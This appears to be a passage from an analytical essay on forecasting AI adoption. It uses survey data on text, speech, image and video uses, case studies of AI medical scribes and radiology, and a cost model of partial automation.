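Exposure forecasts do not have a strong record in general. Anthropic cites a well-known study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Anthropic also finds that people in most occupations use AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

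### A test with held-out tasks

Researchers could settle much of this by treating one kind of work as if it were new and forecasting its AI adoption from the rest. They would need a survey that repeatedly asks the same question about the same tasks. The task questions in the survey by Bick and colleagues come close, but so far they cover only nine months.

For customer service, for example, the researchers would leave out the data from after a cut-off date, make a pooled estimate from any earlier customer service data and the other tasks, and project the curve forward. They would repeat this for every kind of work and compare the errors with those of simpler forecasts.

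The table shows how this might turn out for five invented tasks. Each starts at 5% in year 0 and has a ceiling of 100%. For simplicity, the pooled forecast uses the average speed of the other four tasks, and the straight line repeats the previous year's gain.

| Held-out task | True speed | Actual share in year 3 | Forecast from the other four | Forecast from coding alone | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
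| Coding | 1.2 | 66% | 22% | – | 15% |
| Copywriting | 0.7 | 30% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| Customer service | 0.6 | 24% | 30% | 66% | 12% |
| Office administration | 0.5 | 19% | 32% | 66% | 11% |
| Legal drafting | 0.4 | 15% | 33% | 66% | 10% |

In this example, the pooled forecast misses by 17 points on average and the straight line by 19, so pooling barely helps. The coding curve misses the other four tasks by an average of 44 points. If real data looked like this, the speed of adoption in coding would not predict the speed in other kinds of work, and an average over several kinds would forecast slightly better than a straight line.

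The researchers should hold out whole kinds of work rather than single tasks. Someone who uses AI to write code probably also uses it to test code, so forecasting one from the other would overstate the forecast's accuracy. They also have to discard all data from after the cut-off, including data on the other tasks. Otherwise, if a new model speeds up every task at once, the forecast would use information that nobody had at the cut-off.

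Within a few years, the researchers could check the order and the speed separately, the order by comparing the predicted ranking of the tasks with the actual one, and the speed by the size of the errors. Checking the ceiling would take longer, because adoption has to level off in at least a few kinds of work before anyone can test whether their ceilings predict the ceiling for another kind.

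## Text, images, speech and video

AI helps programmers, lawyers and customer service staff mainly by reading and writing text. Other systems transcribe speech, read X-rays, or make pictures and videos. If these systems spread the way text systems did, a forecaster could use chatbot adoption data to predict the adoption of newer products that have almost no data of their own.

### Use by modality

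Few surveys have repeated identically worded questions about several modalities. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees every year. TechRound reports its figures for 2023, EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* for 2024, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) for 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) covers the public in six countries. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms which types of AI they use. The 2024 figure below is from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2024), and the 2026 figures are from a later ONS article.

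| Who uses AI for what | Earlier | Latest | Same question and group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU firms, analysing text | 2.9% (2023) | 11.8% (2025) | Yes |
| EU firms, generating language | 2.1% (2023) | 8.8% (2025) | Yes |
| EU firms, turning speech into text | 2.5% (2023) | 7.2% (2025) | Yes |
| EU firms, generating pictures, video or audio | – | 9.5% (2025) | One figure only |
| Public, weekly, getting information | 11% (2024) | 24% (2025) | Yes |
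| Public, weekly, making images | 5% (2024) | 9% (2025) | Yes |
| Public, weekly, making video | about 3% (2024) | 3% (2025) | Yes |
| Public, weekly, making audio | about 2% (2024) | 2% (2025) | Yes |
| UK firms, text from language models | 7% (2024) | 18% (2026) | No |
| UK firms, creating visual content | – | 16% (2026) | One figure only |

The two British figures for text don't show a trend, because the 2024 figure covers firms of every size and the 2026 figure covers only those with ten or more employees. An earlier change in the wording of the ONS question had a large effect. When ONS asked about a list of applications that included spam filters, 16% of firms used at least one, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest ONS data shows that 10% of UK businesses plan to adopt*. The figure was 10% under the question ONS introduced in September 2023.

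Two official British surveys also differ on how far images lag behind text. *AI Adoption Research*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees in early 2025 and found that 16% used AI. Of those, 85% used language tools and 35% used image tools. In the ONS survey of June 2026, visual content creation was almost as common as text from language models, but only about half of the firms using AI said they used a language model. Image tools may have caught up in the 15 months between the surveys. But the difference in language tools must come largely from how the questions were asked, since so many firms are unlikely to have given up chatbots.

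Unlike the other surveys, DSIT's asked how long each firm had been using each type of AI. Multiplying these answers by the share of firms using that type gives a rough history of its adoption.

| Share of all UK firms using | Two years earlier | One year earlier | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tools | 0.8% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Image tools (reading or making pictures) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
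| Machine learning | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

In early 2023 language tools, image tools and machine learning had nearly equal adoption shares, so a forecaster could not have predicted from those shares which would grow fastest. Over the next two years the log-odds of adoption rose by about 1.5 a year for language tools, 0.9 for image tools and 0.7 for machine learning. The historical data leave out firms that tried a tool and dropped it, and they rely on managers' memories, so they probably overstate how fast adoption grew.

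DSIT's survey has since had a second round, with 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). The share of firms using any AI doubled to 32% (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026).

### A forecast for 2025

The European figures are good enough for a small out-of-sample test. The table compares three ways of forecasting the 2025 figures from only those for 2023 and 2024: repeating the previous year's gain, extending each type's logistic curve (with a ceiling of 100%), and assuming that every type spreads at the speed of text analysis, the most common use.

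| | 2024 | Straight line | Own logistic curve | Speed borrowed from text analysis | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing text | 6.9% | 10.9% | 15.5% | – | 11.8% |
| Generating language | 5.4% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Speech into text | 4.8% | 7.1% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 7.2% |

The straight-line forecast was almost exactly right for two of the three types and less than a point off for the other. The borrowed speed overestimated speech by four points, more than speech's own curve did. This result doesn't support borrowing, but the test covers only one year and three types, so it can't show that borrowing always fails.

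The curves failed because growth slowed in every modality at once. The log-odds of adoption rose by 0.91 in the first year and 0.59 in the second for text analysis, by 0.98 and 0.53 for language generation, and by 0.68 and 0.43 for speech. The modalities therefore shared a burst of interest after ChatGPT's release, which wore off at a similar rate in each. A forecaster could not have used one modality's slowdown to predict another's, because Eurostat publishes all the figures together.

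The ranking also changed between 2023, when more firms used AI to turn speech into text than to generate language, and 2024, when the order had reversed. Sectors of the American economy, by contrast, kept roughly the same ranking by AI use for eight years.

### Medical scribes

Speech has spread the slowest of the three types in the European data, but one speech product, the AI scribe, spread very quickly. It listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks. The software company Nuance began selling a scribe in 2020 with people correcting the drafts, and a version without them followed in 2023.

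The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California, introduced an AI scribe in October 2023. By the group's count, 3,442 of its doctors used it in the first ten weeks. After a little over a year, 7,260 doctors had used it in 2.57 million visits, figures that Hua (2026) also cites in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*. New users averaged about 340 a week in the first ten weeks and about 70 a week afterwards.

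The scribe's adoption follows the falling curve of a Bass model with almost no imitation, which makes sense because the group offered it to all its doctors at once and none of them had to buy it. The slow part of the curve came earlier, while hospital managers were deciding whether to buy a scribe, and a count of doctors omits it.

Many doctors adopted the scribe, but on average they used it for a small part of their work. The 2.57 million visits come to about 350 per doctor, which a busy family doctor might handle in a month, though some doctors had joined late and others worked mainly in hospital wards. Hua also reports a 44.6% adoption rate at the University of California, San Francisco, across 1.2 million outpatient visits.

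Hua calls the spread of AI scribes one of the fastest diffusions in the history of medicine, based partly on a 2024 survey in which about 66% of American doctors used AI. But that survey counted any use of AI, including looking up research or translating a leaflet, so it is weak evidence of how many doctors use scribes.

The reasons for the fast start are fairly clear. Hua cites a figure that doctors were spending 28% of each appointment typing, so they noticed the gain on the first day, as households did with electric lamps. The scribe runs on a phone, and the doctor checks the note soon after the conversation, while mistakes are easy to spot. Scribes have also generally not needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because they draft records and do not make diagnoses.

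### A Bass coefficient for voice

Hua claims more generally that voice and AI input have an imitation coefficient, q, of 0.8. That would be unusually high, about twice the published average and above the q of any household product in Kohli and colleagues' study. If adoption came almost entirely from imitation, a q of 0.8 would imply a takeover time of about five and a half years.

The evidence for the figure is very thin. Hua shows no adoption series, no fitted curve and no value for p or m, and credits the number to Berman and Israeli (2022). Ron Berman and Ayelet Israeli published a marketing paper that year, but it examines whether analytics dashboards raised online retailers' sales. A source from 2022 also could not have measured the spread of AI scribes or of voice modes in chatbots.

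The number is also not very useful for forecasting without p. If p is 0.03, new adoptions peak after four years, and 69% of eventual users have adopted within five. If p is 0.001, the peak comes after more than eight years, and 6% have adopted within five.

The European figures for speech offer a rough check. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of firms turning speech into text rose by 2.3 points and then by 2.4, which is nearly a straight line. A Bass curve through the three figures has these values of q:

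| Assumed ceiling | Imitation coefficient (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 0.07 |
| 20% of firms | 0.26 |
| 11% of firms | 0.8 |

A q of 0.8 is therefore possible only if adoption of speech recognition levels off at about one firm in nine, and Hua presumably does not assume a ceiling that low. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on so few figures, each rounded to a tenth of a point.

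Hua's distinction between trying a tool and changing a workflow is the more useful part of the argument. Individual doctors took up scribes within months, while hospitals needed 18 to 24 months to rebuild their documentation around them. Hua expects voice to replace typing in 3 to 7 years for high-value tasks such as clinical notes, in 8 to 15 years as the default in adaptable firms, and in 15 to 30 years in heavily regulated sectors. These ranges are judgments, not outputs of the Bass model, but the distinction has good precedents. Four years after the iPhone's launch, 35% of American adults had a smartphone, and they still typed, now on touchscreens. A forecaster who treated smartphone adoption as a decline in typing would have been wrong.

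### AI in radiology

The standard example of a failed forecast comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would read scans better than they did.

By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 800 AI products for radiology, about three quarters of all the AI-enabled medical devices on its list. Use grew more slowly. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI in their practice. Meanwhile, the number of radiologists rose. American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, an early and heavy user of AI, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

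Hinton's forecast was worse about substitution than about diffusion. AI did not replace radiologists, but thirty percent of this cautious profession adopted it within four years, which is not especially slow. Many industrial innovations took far longer.

The number of products partly explains this. Most of them detect one thing, such as a bleed in the brain or a nodule in the lung, so a hospital needs dozens to cover what one radiologist looks for. Each needs separate approval and has to be integrated separately into the hospital's systems. AI reading of medical images therefore consists of a few hundred small markets, and adoption of one product is weak evidence about adoption of another.

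AI also helped less than its test scores suggested. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment in which showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. Their accuracy improved only when they could combine the prediction with other things they knew about the patient. Related work found that it is often better to let AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and give the doubtful ones to people. Hospitals can't easily do that while the law and their insurers expect a doctor to sign every report.

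### Why the last gains cost most

Li and colleagues offer an economic explanation for this kind of partial adoption. Their model concerns computer vision, AI that interprets images. A firm has Y decisions to make, such as scans to read, and each takes a worker τ hours at a wage of w. A fraction δ of the work consists of looking at images, and an AI system with accuracy a saves a share r(a) of that part. With AI, the firm's total cost is

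cost = wτY × [1 − δ r(a)] + κ(a, Y)

where κ is the cost of building and running the system. The firm picks the accuracy that makes the total smallest, or does without AI.

Li and colleagues calculate r from how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a scan could show any of 32 equally likely conditions, so that identifying the right one takes five yes-or-no questions. If the system narrows the list to four, two questions remain, so it saves three fifths of the radiologist's looking time.

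The term κ rises steeply with accuracy. AI models improve with more data, more training and greater size, but each improvement costs more than the last. In a hypothetical hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year at a labour cost of $20 each, with δ at 0.8, the figures might be:

| Accuracy | Looking time saved (r) | Labour saved | Cost of AI | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | $0.64 million | $0.10 million | $0.54 million |
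| 90% | 60% | $0.96 million | $0.25 million | $0.71 million |
| 95% | 75% | $1.20 million | $0.60 million | $0.60 million |
| 99% | 100% | $1.60 million | $2.00 million | −$0.40 million |

The hospital does best with a 90% accurate system and radiologists who do the remaining work. Full automation is possible but loses money. A Fisher-Pry curve fitted to the hospital's early progress would continue past this level of partial automation.

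If ten hospitals share the same systems and each pays a tenth of the cost, full automation of the image work becomes the cheapest choice. The net saving then rises with every step and reaches $1.4 million at 99%.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. If each firm builds its own system, it pays to automate tasks that account for about 11% of the wages for this kind of work, and most of that automation is partial. If one provider serves the whole economy, the share is much larger, and the systems firms adopt do most of each task. This qualifies their conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, because most firms now get their AI from cheap services. DSIT found that about 70% of firms using language or image tools had bought them ready-made.

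The model leaves out some things that mattered in radiology. It holds wages and the set of tasks fixed, and it leaves out the costs of approval and lawsuits. It also counts only the labour saved as a gain from accuracy, not the added value of an AI system that is better than people. So it explains why hospitals would stop short of full automation better than it predicts when any of them would start.

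Applying the model to the other cases gives a reason for their different speeds. A scribe's draft can be useful at a modest level of accuracy because the doctor can correct it with little effort. A scan reader has to be nearly perfect before a radiologist can skip a scan, and the final gains in accuracy are the most expensive. The two products could be equally good technically and still have very different adoption ceilings.

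### Pictures and video

Making pictures needs even less accuracy, since anyone can see whether a picture will do and ask for another. OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025 and said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures with it in the first week. That was roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's 500 million or so weekly users at the time. No household durable has spread that fast, and the generator did so only because its users already had an account and a device and were in the habit of using ChatGPT.

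The first-week total, about five pictures per person, is a poor measure of lasting use because it includes people who made one picture and never came back. The Reuters Institute's weekly figure is better because it excludes people who have stopped. It shows that weekly use of image generation rose from 5% to 9% of the public in a year, a large gain but much smaller than the launch suggested.

Unlike image generation, weekly use of video generation stayed at about 3%, although the same people had the same phones and often the same accounts. A forecast that assumed video would grow as fast as image generation would have predicted 5.5%. Price is one likely reason for the difference. When OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, only paying subscribers could use it, while free users of ChatGPT could make pictures within days of the image generator's 2025 launch. People may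 also have less use for video. The survey can't separate these reasons, and video tools have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so flat use over that year does not mean the ceiling on adoption is 3%.

### What carries over

The ChatGPT launch shows how much a new modality can gain from an existing product. But among firms, little of the growth so far has come from users of one type of AI adding another. In the ONS survey, AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, while the average number of types per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The total number of uses therefore rose 3.3-fold, the product of a 2.9-fold rise in the share of firms using AI and a 1.1-fold rise in types per user. If having one type made the next one easy to adopt, the average should have risen faster.

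This is partly because many firms use AI lightly. Only 10% of the firms using AI in the ONS survey said they used it extensively. A firm with an account can easily try a second tool, but it still needs a reason to use it.

Existing users, devices and accounts mostly help predict how quickly people will try a new modality, especially when a company adds it free to a product they already have. They are much less useful for predicting how much work it will take over, which depends on how much harm a mistake does and who catches it. Both vary more with the task, such as writing a clinical note or reading a chest X-ray, than with whether the model handles speech or images. Regulatory approval doesn't carry over either. For example, FDA clearance for a lung-nodule detector doesn't cover a stroke detector from the same company.

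Forecasters have to work out separately how each product is paid for. Hospitals buy AI scribes out of their own budgets because doctors want them and typing is expensive. American insurers usually pay nothing extra when a radiologist uses AI, so the hospital has to recover the cost by reading more scans. If insurers began to pay for AI readings, adoption could jump even if the technology did not improve, and no curve fitted to the adoption of text, speech or earlier imaging products would predict the jump.
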